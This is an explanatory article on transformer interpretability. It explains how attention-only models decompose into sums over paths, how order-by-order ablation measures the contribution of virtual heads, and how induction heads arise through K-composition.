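# How much of a transformer's behaviour do its shortest paths explain?

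## Transformers as sums over paths

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of short units and, at each position, predicts the next unit. It has a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to what the earlier layers produced instead of replacing it. Information from an input word can therefore reach the prediction by skipping every layer or by passing through one layer or several in succession.

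If the layers contain only attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text, the prediction is exactly a sum with one term per route. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) turned this sum into a working tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers can often read off what the few short routes do, but the long routes are far more numerous and much harder to describe. The algebra doesn't guarantee that the short routes account for nearly all of the prediction.

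### From tokens to a loss

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a running sum to which every later layer adds.

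An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, typically 12 in small models. Each head reads the residual stream at the current and earlier positions, and writes to the current position by adding a vector to the stream there. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

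The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens, and its unit is the nat. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8 nats. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports losses on held-out web text of 3.10 nats for the smallest GPT-2 and 2.56 for the largest. Some papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 22 and 13, so the smallest model does as well on average as a uniform guess among 22 candidates. A fall of 0.1 nats in the loss means that the typical probability of the correct token rises by about a tenth.

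### One attention head

A head does two separable things. It fixes how much each position draws on each earlier position, and it fixes what gets carried over.

The attention pattern A describes the first. It is a square table of weights in which the entry A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. Each row sums to one, and later positions get zero. A matrix called W_OV describes the second. It is the product of two smaller steps: W_V compresses the 768 entries of the stream to a short vector, often of 64 entries, and W_O expands the result back to 768. If x_j is the stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

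Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

or, for all positions at once,

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x.

The tensor product symbol ⊗ here means only that A mixes vectors across positions while W_OV acts on each vector separately. Everything below depends on the fact that when one such operation follows another, the factors on each side of ⊗ multiply independently: (A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = AB ⊗ WV.

The head computes the pattern A from the stream. It produces a query and a key at each position, and the dot product of the query at i with the key at j gives an attention score, which a softmax converts into a weight. The query and key weights can be combined into a single matrix, W_QK. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that produces A the QK circuit and the part that determines what it writes the OV circuit.

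### Freezing the attention patterns

A head is nonlinear only because of its attention pattern, A. W_OV is a fixed matrix, but A is computed from the input by taking a product of the residual stream with itself and then applying a softmax, so doubling the input does not simply double the output.

Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment that runs the model twice on the same text. The first run is normal, and the experimenter records every attention pattern. In the second run, each head uses its recorded pattern instead of computing a new one. The predictions are identical, but the second run uses only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, so its logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

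Each text produces its own patterns and hence its own linear function, so a frozen model describes only what the network did on one input, not the network in general. The method is still used despite this limit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a standard approach" and uses it to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model chose where to attend, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. With frozen patterns, the trace showed a direct link from the letter B in the question to the answer B. That link is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why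 the model attended to B rather than A or C.

### Multiplying out the layers

With frozen patterns, a layer of heads maps the stream x to x plus the sum of the heads' outputs. In the notation above the layer is the operator Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h, where Id leaves the stream as it is and h runs over the heads. A one-layer model embeds, applies this operator and unembeds:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

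Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

The product had one factor per layer. The sum has one term per path from input to output.

The first term is the direct path, which runs from the embedding straight to the unembedding. It moves no information between positions, so it depends only on the current token and can contribute at most bigram statistics, or which tokens tend to follow which. The standard example is "Obama" after "Barack". In a model with other terms, the direct path need not match the bigram frequencies exactly, because the attention heads predict part of them too.

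Each remaining term involves a single attention head. In a one-layer model, it links an earlier source token, the current token, and a candidate for the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram because any amount of text may lie between the source and the current token. For example, "keep" followed later by "in" can raise the score of "mind". The head stores this information in two separate tables, with source and current token in the QK circuit and source and next token in the OV circuit. As a result, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in their one-layer models.

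A second layer contributes a second bracket, and the algebra is that of (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. The direct path and the single-head terms reappear, now with heads from both layers. The new terms correspond to ab. For a head g in the first layer and a head h in the second, the term is

A^h A^g ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E).

This has the same form as a single-head term, with A^h A^g as its attention pattern and W_OV^h W_OV^g as its OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head, although it is not a separate component of the model.

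Suppose that g and h both attend to the previous token, and the text is "the cat sat". At "cat", head g writes information about "the" into the stream. One layer later, head h reads the stream at "cat" and copies that information to "sat". The information has moved two places, and the product A^h A^g is the pattern "previous token of the previous token". Elhage and colleagues report that they often see heads that attend one token back but do not see heads that attend two back. They suggest that virtual heads may already supply the useful information from the token two back. More abstract combinations are also possible, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

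A path's order is the number of heads it goes through. The direct path has order 0, single-head terms have order 1, and virtual heads have order 2 or more. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had derived the same decomposition for a different purpose, and they call the order path length. They treat skipping a layer as an extra head, number 0, which attends only to its own position and changes nothing. A path is then a choice of one head per layer.

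*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both the path sum and a coarser sum that is easy to confuse with it. Since every component adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum of one contribution per component. But the contribution of a head in layer 10 includes everything the head read from layers 1 to 9, so it combines paths of order 1 to 10. A large direct contribution from one head to the logits is therefore no evidence that short paths matter.

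### Three kinds of composition

Virtual heads arise when a later head moves content that an earlier head has already moved. This is called V-composition, after the value vectors that W_V produces. A later head can also use an earlier head's output to determine where it attends. In Q-composition, the earlier output enters the later head's query, changing which keys it matches. In K-composition, the earlier output enters the keys, changing which earlier positions match the query.

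The expansion of the logits contains only V-composition, because Q- and K-composition affect only the attention pattern A, which is frozen. They appear when the attention score of a second-layer head is expanded instead. The head reads the sum of the embedding and the first layer's output, and this sum enters the score twice, once on the query side and once on the key side. Multiplying out gives terms that involve the tokens alone, terms with Q-composition, terms with K-composition, and terms with both.

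Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, keeps all three kinds of composition in one sum. For two layers, the sum has ten types of term: three without composition, one each for Q, K and V, and four that combine them. Taylor's version is an approximation, similar to perturbation theory in physics, because a softmax does not act separately on the parts of a sum. The frozen version is exact and has four types of term.

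A second-layer head whose attention pattern depends entirely on a first-layer head still counts as a single-head term, provided the content it moves comes straight from the embedding. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, work this way through K-composition. "Order 1" therefore means that the moved content passed through one head, even if other heads helped determine where that head attended. The simple skip-trigram reading of single-head terms strictly holds only for first-layer heads.

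### Biases and layer normalization

The equations so far omit a real transformer's MLP layers, which apply a non-linear function at each position, so the expansion cannot continue through them. Two smaller omissions also affect attention-only models.

Biases, the constants that many layers add to their output, don't prevent a transformer from being written as a sum over paths. Dong and colleagues show that when the attention patterns are frozen, all the biases together add one term that does not depend on the input, whatever the number of layers and heads.

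Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Everything except the division is a fixed linear step plus a constant, so it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the input, so the usual solution is to record the standard deviations in the normal run and freeze them, as with the attention patterns. Each path is then multiplied by a constant at every layer it goes through. Elhage and colleagues point out that these constants differ for paths through different layers, which makes the paths' sizes hard to compare.

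A sum with frozen scales is exact for the run that supplied them, but it is much less accurate at predicting what happens when a term is removed and the model recomputes its scales. Baroni and colleagues tested this with the smallest GPT-2 on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For every head, they calculated the direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the final scale frozen. They then subtracted the head's output from the stream, let the scale readjust, and measured how much the logit changed. The two results differed by 49% of the average size of the real effect. They also retrained the GPT-2 models briefly while replacing each division with a fixed constant, one at a time. In the retrained version of the smallest model the disagreement vanished, and even in the largest model, removing the division raised the loss by only about 0.03 nats. The division therefore contributes little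 to the quality of the predictions, but it can badly distort an estimate of what one head contributes, so an experiment that removes paths has to specify whether the scales stay frozen.

### How many paths there are

In a model with L layers of H heads each, a path of order k passes through one head in each of k layers and bypasses the heads in the others. There are (L choose k) ways to pick the layers and H^k ways to pick the heads, so there are (L choose k) × H^k such paths, as Dong and colleagues state. The total over all orders is (H + 1)^L, because each layer offers H heads and one bypass. The same counting method works for image models. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a path at each block of a vision transformer takes one of 12 heads or bypasses them all.

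| Path order | 2 layers of 12 heads | 12 layers of 12 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 | none | 380,160 |
| 10 | none | about 4.1 × 10^12 |
| 11 | none | about 8.9 × 10^12 |
| 12 | none | about 8.9 × 10^12 |
| All orders | 169 | 13^12, about 2.3 × 10^13 |

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads. Without its MLP layers, it has roughly 23 trillion paths, about 94% of which go through ten or more heads. A determined researcher could sort through the fewer than 10,000 paths of order 2 or less, but nobody could inspect all 23 trillion. Kamath and colleagues ran into the same growth in the number of paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they wanted to know which heads carried a signal between two distant layers. They avoided it by breaking the trace at every layer, so that each link involves only paths through one head. Long routes then appear as chains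 of short links.

Truncation at order k keeps all paths through at most k heads and drops the rest. It works only if the dropped paths contribute little in total. The number of dropped paths doesn't determine that total, because a path through many heads may contribute almost nothing. Knowing that each long path is tiny doesn't help much either, because trillions of tiny terms can add up or cancel.

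Taylor gives a reason to expect that few terms matter. A head writes into a small part of the stream, perhaps 64 dimensions out of 768, and later heads read from similarly small parts. This leaves room for most heads not to interact. When a later head's W_V does not pick up what an earlier head wrote, the virtual head they form is close to zero. But Taylor also notes that twelve heads of 64 dimensions fill all 768, so unless their contributions are small, a fair number of heads must interact with heads in the previous layer.

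Elhage and colleagues see a reason to expect the opposite in larger models. As layers are added, the number of virtual heads grows much faster than the number of real ones. A real head is also large for a small task such as checking whether a passage is in the past tense, and a model could do many such tasks more efficiently with virtual heads. Both arguments are about what an architecture makes possible, which training may or may not produce.

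The obvious test is to delete the paths of one order and see how much the loss rises. Contributions to the logits add up exactly across paths, but losses do not, because the loss is calculated after a softmax and a logarithm. How much the order-2 terms reduce the loss therefore depends on which other terms are already included. The natural convention is to start with the direct path, add one order at a time, and record how far the loss falls at each step. This fall is the marginal loss reduction of that order, and Elhage and colleagues found a way to compute it without listing the paths.

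## Order-by-order ablation of a two-layer language model

Elhage and colleagues began their analysis of a two-layer attention-only model by ignoring its virtual attention heads. They had multiplied the weights of first-layer and second-layer heads together and found no significant V-composition. That test covers only one pair of heads at a time, so the 144 pairs in a model with 12 heads per layer could still matter together. To rule this out, they had to remove all the virtual heads at once and measure how much worse the predictions became.

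Researchers call this kind of removal ablation. It is usually easy, because the experimenter can multiply the part's output by zero. But a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation, so it has no output of its own to zero. Zeroing one of the two real heads that form it would also delete that head's single-head term. Computing the expanded equation term by term would avoid the problem, but it is slow and becomes exponentially slower with depth. Elhage and colleagues found a much faster method, which they call term importance analysis.

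### Rerunning the model on its own outputs

The method runs the model several times on the same text. In every run after the first, each head still reads the stream and computes an output, but the experimenter saves that output and instead adds the head's output from the previous run to the stream.

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns. Every later run uses these patterns.
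2. Run the model again. Save each head's output and put zeros in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run the model again. Save each head's new output, and put the output saved in the previous run in its place. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, always inserting the outputs from the run before.

Step 2 leaves only the embedding in the stream, so the logits come from the direct path alone. Every head in both layers reads only the embedding, and its saved output is what it would contribute as a single-head term. Step 3 puts these saved outputs into the stream, so the logits now contain the direct path and all the single-head terms. In the same run, the second-layer heads read a stream that includes the first layer's outputs, so their newly saved outputs include paths through two heads. The next run adds those paths to the logits, which then include every path in a two-layer model.

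Let run 0 be the run with zeros, and let h_t be the output that head h saves in run t. For any depth, the argument uses induction to show that h_t is the sum of all paths that end at h and pass through at most t + 1 heads, including h.

In run 0, h reads only the embedding, so h_0 is the path through h alone and the claim holds. Suppose the claim holds for run t − 1. In run t, h reads the embedding plus g_(t−1) for every head g in an earlier layer. By assumption, g_(t−1) contains all the paths that end at g and use at most t heads. With its pattern frozen, h is linear, so it acts on each of these paths separately and extends each by one head. It also acts on the embedding, which gives the path through h alone. Any longer path that ends at h has exactly one head immediately before h, so no path is missing or appears twice, and the claim holds for run t.

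In run t, the unembedding acts on the embedding plus the outputs saved in run t − 1, so the logits are the sum of all paths through at most t heads. This is truncation at order t. A path passes through at most one head per layer, so no path in an L-layer model has more than L heads. Run L therefore includes every path and reproduces the normal run exactly, as would any later run.

The same argument fits into one line of algebra. Stack all the outputs saved in run t into one long vector y_t. Let b be what the heads produce from the embedding alone, and let N be the linear map that sends each head's output through the heads of later layers. Then

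y_t = b + N y_(t−1) = b + Nb + N²b + … + N^t b.

N only ever sends information forward to later layers, so applying it L times gives zero and the sum ends by itself.

An L-layer model needs L + 2 runs, including the first, which records the patterns. For the smallest GPT-2 without its MLP layers, 14 runs would cover all 23 trillion paths and give the loss at every truncation from order 0 to order 12. The difference between two successive losses is the marginal loss reduction of one order. Order 0 has no earlier loss to compare with, so it needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is a model whose logits are all zero, which guesses uniformly.

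### A worked example

Suppose a toy model has two layers with one head in each, its residual stream is a single number, and the input is 1. Each frozen head multiplies what it reads by a constant, 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and adds the result to the stream. In a normal run, the first head raises the stream to 1.5. The second head reads 1.5 and adds 0.6, so the logit is 2.1. This is the sum of 1 from the direct path, 0.5 + 0.4 from the single-head paths, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the virtual head, which is the path through both heads.

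Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, this number is the logit z of the correct token, and the other token's logit stays at 0. The probability of the correct token is then 1/(1 + e^−z), and the loss is ln(1 + e^−z). With no paths, z is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.6931 nats.

| Run | Inserted for heads 1 and 2 | Saved from heads 1 and 2 | Logit | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3133 |
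| 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.1394 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.1155 |

In run 1, the second head reads 1.5 instead of 1, so its saved output rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The extra 0.2 is the virtual head's contribution, which reaches the logit in run 2.

Orders 0, 1 and 2 reduce the loss by 0.380, 0.174 and 0.024 nats. The virtual head supplies almost 10% of the final logit but only 4% of the total loss reduction. If the same virtual head were added first, it would move the logit from 0 to 0.2 and reduce the loss by 0.095 nats, four times as much as when it is added last. If it were added after the direct path but before the single-head terms, it would reduce the loss by 0.050 nats.

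The figures differ because the loss flattens as the logit rises. Its steepness equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong token. At a logit of 0 that probability is 0.5, so a small increase in the logit reduces the loss by half the size of the increase. At 1.9 it is 0.13, and the same increase reduces the loss by about a quarter as much. When all the terms push towards the correct token, a term therefore gets less credit the later it is counted.

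Adding a term last can also raise its score. If the two gains are instead −0.5 and −0.4, the virtual head still contributes +0.2 because the signs cancel, but the single-head terms lower the logit from 1 to 0.1. The prediction is then close to even odds, and adding the same 0.2 reduces the loss by 0.090 nats. A term's marginal score therefore depends on the order in which terms are added and on where the other terms have left the model on the loss curve.

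Adding the longest paths last is the right way to test whether truncation is safe. In the example, the loss rises by exactly 0.024 nats if the model keeps everything except its virtual head. This figure is a poor measure of how much the virtual head does, because the head's effect on the loss depends on the order in which paths are added. Averaging over all six possible orders would give 0.057 nats. Another option is to score paths by their share of a change in the output instead of by loss, as *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* does with scores that add up to the whole change.

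### Removing an order and removing a head

The second run zeroes every head at once, and the later runs put progressively longer paths back. This procedure is easy to confuse with the more common removal of individual heads. Schoeninger (2023), in notes for a reading group, wrongly describes the second run as zeroing the head of interest, and *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) misdescribes the outputs as "progressively zeroed out".

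The two procedures give different results even in the toy model. Deleting the first head lowers the logit by 0.7, to 1.4, and deleting the second lowers it by 0.6, to 1.5. These drops total 1.3, although attention adds only 1.1 to the logit, because both deletions remove the path that runs through both heads. In any model with frozen patterns, adding up the effects of single-head deletions counts each path once for every head on it. A large effect from deleting one head could therefore come from either the short or the long paths through it.

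*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a follow-up from the same research group, describes two ways to delete a single head. Full ablation replaces the head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream change, including later attention patterns. Pattern-preserving ablation freezes the attention patterns, so deleting the head can change what later heads move but not where they attend. The paper explains full ablation only for comparison and reports results from pattern-preserving ablation. Like the term importance analysis, this method freezes attention patterns, but it removes one head and all the paths through it, whatever their order.

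How much it matters to freeze the attention patterns depends on what the removed heads do. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) tried removing heads with and without freezing and reports similar results. This is some evidence that freezing matters little when a limited set of heads is removed, but it doesn't carry over to a run that removes every head in the model. If the patterns could change in such a run, second-layer heads that rely on the first layer to locate their target would attend to the wrong positions.

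### The result for each order

Elhage and colleagues tested one of a small family of models that they trained for the purpose, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer and a context of 2,048 tokens. GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, where the value vectors can pick it up, but these models add it only when a head computes its queries and keys. Position can therefore influence where a head attends, but every term in the expansion carries information only about tokens.

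The order-2 terms had what the paper calls "a pretty small marginal effect". Most of the reduction in loss came from the direct path and the single-head terms, so the researchers concluded that anyone trying to understand such a model should study those first and leave the virtual heads aside. Order 2 is the last order in a two-layer model, so its marginal effect is the whole increase in loss from removing every virtual head from the trained network. Because that increase was small, the many small terms in this model do not add up to a large effect, which was the original worry. The result also meets Taylor's condition for such expansions to be worth writing down, which is that relatively few terms, preferably of low order, account for most of the model's behaviour.

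Elhage and colleagues then divided the single-head terms by layer. The second-layer heads accounted for more of the benefit than the first-layer heads, and the researchers advised concentrating on them. The saved outputs make this split easy, because after run 0 the experimenter can insert one layer's outputs and leave the other's at zero. As in the toy example, the results depend on the order of insertion. If heads in both layers predict some of the same tokens, the measured benefit of whichever layer is inserted first includes the overlap.

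A first-layer head can be important even if its single-head term is weak. One first-layer head in this model attends mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer induction heads use its output to determine where they attend. The recorded attention patterns preserve this K-composition in every run, including run 0, where the first layer writes nothing into the residual stream.

The second-layer heads in a model truncated at order 1 still attend to positions they could find only by using the first layer's output, and the test attributes all of the resulting benefit to their single-head terms. The truncated model is therefore not equivalent to a one-layer model with 24 heads. Elhage and colleagues stress that the result shows only that V-composition is unimportant, and they note that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- and K-composition. For instance, one could keep the recorded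 queries but compute the second layer's keys from the truncated stream, and measure how much the loss rises.

Average loss can also miss rare behaviour. If virtual heads reduced the loss on one token in a hundred by 2 nats and did nothing elsewhere, the average would fall by only 0.02 nats, so they could be essential to some narrow skill and still look dispensable on ordinary text. A term's effects can also cancel in the average if it helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The low figure shows that truncation at order 1 does little harm on average, but it does not show that every prediction stays intact.

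The researchers tested only one model, and they cautioned that the order-2 terms "may very well be more important in other — especially larger — models" because the number of virtual heads grows rapidly with depth.

### The correction to the composition diagram

The first sign that virtual heads hardly mattered had come from a diagram of composition between the two layers. For each pair of heads, it showed how strongly the later head's weights pick up what the earlier head writes. For V-composition the score is

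‖W_OV^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_OV^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖),

where g is the first-layer head, h is the second-layer head, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If h ignores everything that g writes, the product is zero. Elhage and colleagues also subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. The diagram showed one first-layer head with strong K-composition into a few second-layer heads, and no significant Q- or V-composition.

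Chris Olah, a co-author, later published a correction. The matrices are very large but of low rank, and the team had written a software library to multiply them efficiently. To compute some quantities, the library swapped the order of the factors. This is valid for the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA, but the library mistakenly did it for the Frobenius norm too, which can differ between the two products. For example, let A and B be two-by-two matrices, where A has a 1 in its top right corner, B has a 1 in its top left corner, and all other entries are zero. Then AB is zero, while BA equals A and has norm 1. The eigenvalues of both products are all zero, so checking them would not have caught the error.

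For K-composition, the faulty score was high when a second-layer head built its queries from the same part of the residual stream into which the first-layer head had moved information. Induction heads do this with the head that attends to the previous token, so the score was high for them and filtered out other composition. This is perhaps why the diagram looked so convincing.

The corrected diagram shows K-composition with the previous-token head as strong as in the original, but more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah connects this to the more elaborate induction circuits the team had seen in other models, where heads match on more than one preceding token.

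The bug affected only that diagram. The term importance analysis runs the model, swaps outputs and measures the loss. It never calculates the norm of a product of weight matrices, so the error could not affect its result. Elhage and colleagues introduced the ablation as a second check on something the weights already seemed to show, but with the original diagram withdrawn, it is now the main evidence that virtual heads contribute little in this model.

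The ablation is better evidence for that conclusion than composition scores, which depend only on the weights. Two heads with a high score can still form a useless virtual head if their attention patterns rarely connect positions that matter, and a low-scoring pair can be useful if the little information that passes between them is directly relevant to the next token. The ablation's result also depends on the attention patterns and the text, and it measures the combined effect of all the pairs.

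### Zeros, averages and frozen scales

Run 0 starts from zeros, which many ablation studies avoid. Later layers may have come to rely on a head's average output over ordinary text as a constant. Setting the output to zero removes that constant along with the information, and losing the constant can make the head seem more important than it is. One remedy is to replace the output with its average. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this for selected heads, using each head's mean output on natural text, and measures the rise in loss over 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages. Another remedy is resampling, which usually means inserting the same head's output on a different text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses both zeros and a cruder form of resampling that inserts the output of a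 randomly chosen different head.

Starting with zeros in run 0 has an advantage in a test of path order that it lacks elsewhere, because it makes each later run equal to a truncated sum of paths. If run 0 used averages instead, the algorithm would still reach the exact model in run L, because the starting values drop out once they have passed through every layer. But run 0 would then contain the direct path plus the average contribution of all the heads, and the higher orders would account only for departures from the average.

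In the toy model, suppose that the input is 1 on this text but 0.5 on average. The heads' average outputs are then 0.25 and 0.3, so run 0 gives a logit of 1.55 instead of 1, and the next two runs give 2.0 and 2.1. The three loss reductions become 0.501, 0.066 and 0.011 nats, compared with 0.380, 0.174 and 0.024 when we use zeros. The total is the same, but the virtual head's share falls by about half. Both divisions are valid, but using zeros measures the effect of truncating the sum, while using averages measures how much each order adds to what the model does on a typical text.

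Ablating with zeros makes the low orders hard to interpret on their own. Run 0 removes every head, which never happened during training. The direct path learned only the bigram statistics that the heads don't cover, so it predicts worse than a model trained without attention layers, which would learn all of them. The loss in run 0 is therefore a poor measure of how well the current token alone can predict the next one, and part of the improvement at order 1 may come from filling a gap that removing the heads created.

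Layer normalization poses a similar problem, because the path expansion is exact only if the normalization scales, like the attention patterns, come from the normal run. In their list of steps, Elhage and colleagues save and reuse the patterns but don't mention the scales. The choice matters only where the second layer and the unembedding read the stream, since the first layer always reads the bare embedding. Suppose the entries of the full stream have twice the standard deviation of those of the embedding. With scales from the normal run, the direct path contributes the same logits to run 0 as to the normal run. If run 0 computes its own scales, it divides by a number half as large, and the direct path's logits double. That could lower or raise the loss, depending on whether the direct path is mostly right or mostly wrong.

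The final run's loss matches the normal loss whether the scales are frozen or each run computes its own, so you can't tell from it which method an experimenter used. Even if every run computes its own scales, the first layer's outputs are correct from run 0, the second layer's from run 1, and so on up the stack. The same is true if every run computes its own attention patterns. Freezing is needed only so that the intermediate runs correspond to truncation at a definite order.

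Baroni and colleagues found that estimating the effect of removing a single head from GPT-2 with frozen scales gives an error about half the size of the typical effect. In the two-layer result, the low orders are the most vulnerable to this error. Run 1 leaves out only the virtual heads, so if their combined output is small compared with the rest of the stream, the scales barely change. The finding about order 2 is therefore probably the most reliable of the three, although a small effect on the loss doesn't prove that the output is small.

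### Other attention-only models

A much smaller model gives the opposite result. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained transformers on a simplified language puzzle. In the original puzzle, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The simplified version uses six-token sequences with a vocabulary of six names and two markers, which allows just 60 different sequences. The models have no MLP layers or layer normalization, so the path expansion is exact once the attention patterns are fixed.

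One of them has two layers with one head each, the same shape as the toy model above. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's input, separately for its queries, keys and values. Subtracting it from the values alone leaves the attention pattern unchanged and removes the model's only virtual head, so it is an exact truncation at order 1. This reduced accuracy by about 93%, compared with about 100% for the queries and 27% for the keys. The paper's abstract describes the model as composing mainly through query-key interactions, but removing the virtual head reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing Q-composition.

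The puzzle can be solved without a virtual head. Adhikari also trained a one-layer model with two heads, where every path has order 0 or 1, and it solved all the sequences. One head raises the scores of both names, and the other raises the correct name's score and lowers the wrong one's. So one trained network can depend on order 2 while another solves the same task without it. An ablation measures what a particular set of weights relies on, and the lower orders of the two-layer model had never learned to solve the task alone.

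Several differences could explain why this model relies on its virtual head and the language model of Elhage and colleagues doesn't. This model has one head per layer, so the second layer can't divide its computation among several heads. Each head is also as wide as the whole stream (8 dimensions), so the second head can't avoid the first head's output by reading from a different part of the stream, as a 64-dimensional head in a 768-dimensional stream can. The measure also differs, because this model is tested on its accuracy at a single task. A language model could rely just as heavily on virtual heads for a puzzle like this, and removing them would barely change its average loss on ordinary text.

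Deeper attention-only language models would be the natural next test, and suitable ones exist. In *Polysemantic Attention Head in a 4-Layer Transformer*, Janiak, cmathw and StefanHex (2023) focused on one head in a model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. They found that the head has many different attention patterns, all relevant to the model's performance. They did not measure the loss by path order, which takes six runs for a four-layer model. No one appears to have published the term importance analysis for an attention-only language model with three or more layers. The 2026 review, written more than four years after the original paper, repeats the remark that virtual heads may matter more in larger models without citing a test.

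## Induction heads: composition inside attention patterns

Virtual heads contribute little to the two-layer language model's predictions, but its two layers still depend heavily on each other. A first-layer head and several second-layer heads work together to continue repeated sequences, which neither layer could do alone. The order-2 terms don't capture this cooperation because the first-layer head affects where the later heads attend, not what they move.

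### A short repeated sequence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, uses the sequence A B C A B as its example. C followed the first B, so a model that continues the repetition predicts C after the second B. Two heads are enough:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At C, it writes "the previous token was B" into the residual stream.
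2. In the second layer, an induction head at the final B computes a query from the token B. This query matches any key that contains "the previous token was B".
3. Only the position of C has such a key, so the induction head attends there.
4. The induction head reads the token C at that position and raises the score of C as the next token.

| Position | Token | Previous token, as written into the key | Match with the query from the final B |
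|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

A first-layer head cannot do this because its attention score for two positions depends only on the tokens there and their positions, so C gets the same score whether or not B came before it. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained therefore copy more crudely, repeating an earlier token wherever it is a plausible continuation in general. Induction heads use what followed the current token earlier in the text, so they work even on random tokens repeated several times. If the current token hasn't occurred before, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

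In the expansion of the logits, the induction head h appears as

A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

This is a single-head term, and the previous-token head g enters it only through A^h.

The same two heads also form a virtual head, with pattern A^h A^g. In the example, this pattern leads from the final B to C and from there to the first B. The virtual head therefore carries information about B to a position where the token is already B, which is of little use. So V-composition can add almost nothing even when two heads depend on each other completely for their attention.

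### The expansion of the attention scores

The previous-token head's contribution becomes visible in the second layer's attention scores. Let e_i be the embedding at position i, and let u_i be the sum of everything the first-layer heads write there. Leaving out positional information and layer normalization, the score between query position i and key position j is

s_ij = (e_i + u_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + u_j).

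Multiplying out gives four types of term:

| Term | What it compares |
|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | the two tokens alone |
| u_iᵀ W_QK e_j | first-layer output in the query (Q-composition) |
| **e_iᵀ W_QK u_j** | **first-layer output in the key (K-composition)** |
| u_iᵀ W_QK u_j | first-layer output on both sides |

If g attends only to the previous token, its part of u_j is W_OV^g e_(j−1), and its K-composition term becomes

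e_iᵀ (W_QK W_OV^g) e_(j−1).

This compares the current token with the token before position j. For induction, the matrix in brackets has to give a high score when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked this with the matrix's eigenvalues, which are mostly positive if tokens tend to match themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in this matrix and in their OV circuits, which have to copy. The researchers had picked these heads partly for their large K-composition, but a large matrix product can have eigenvalues of either sign, so the check was not circular.

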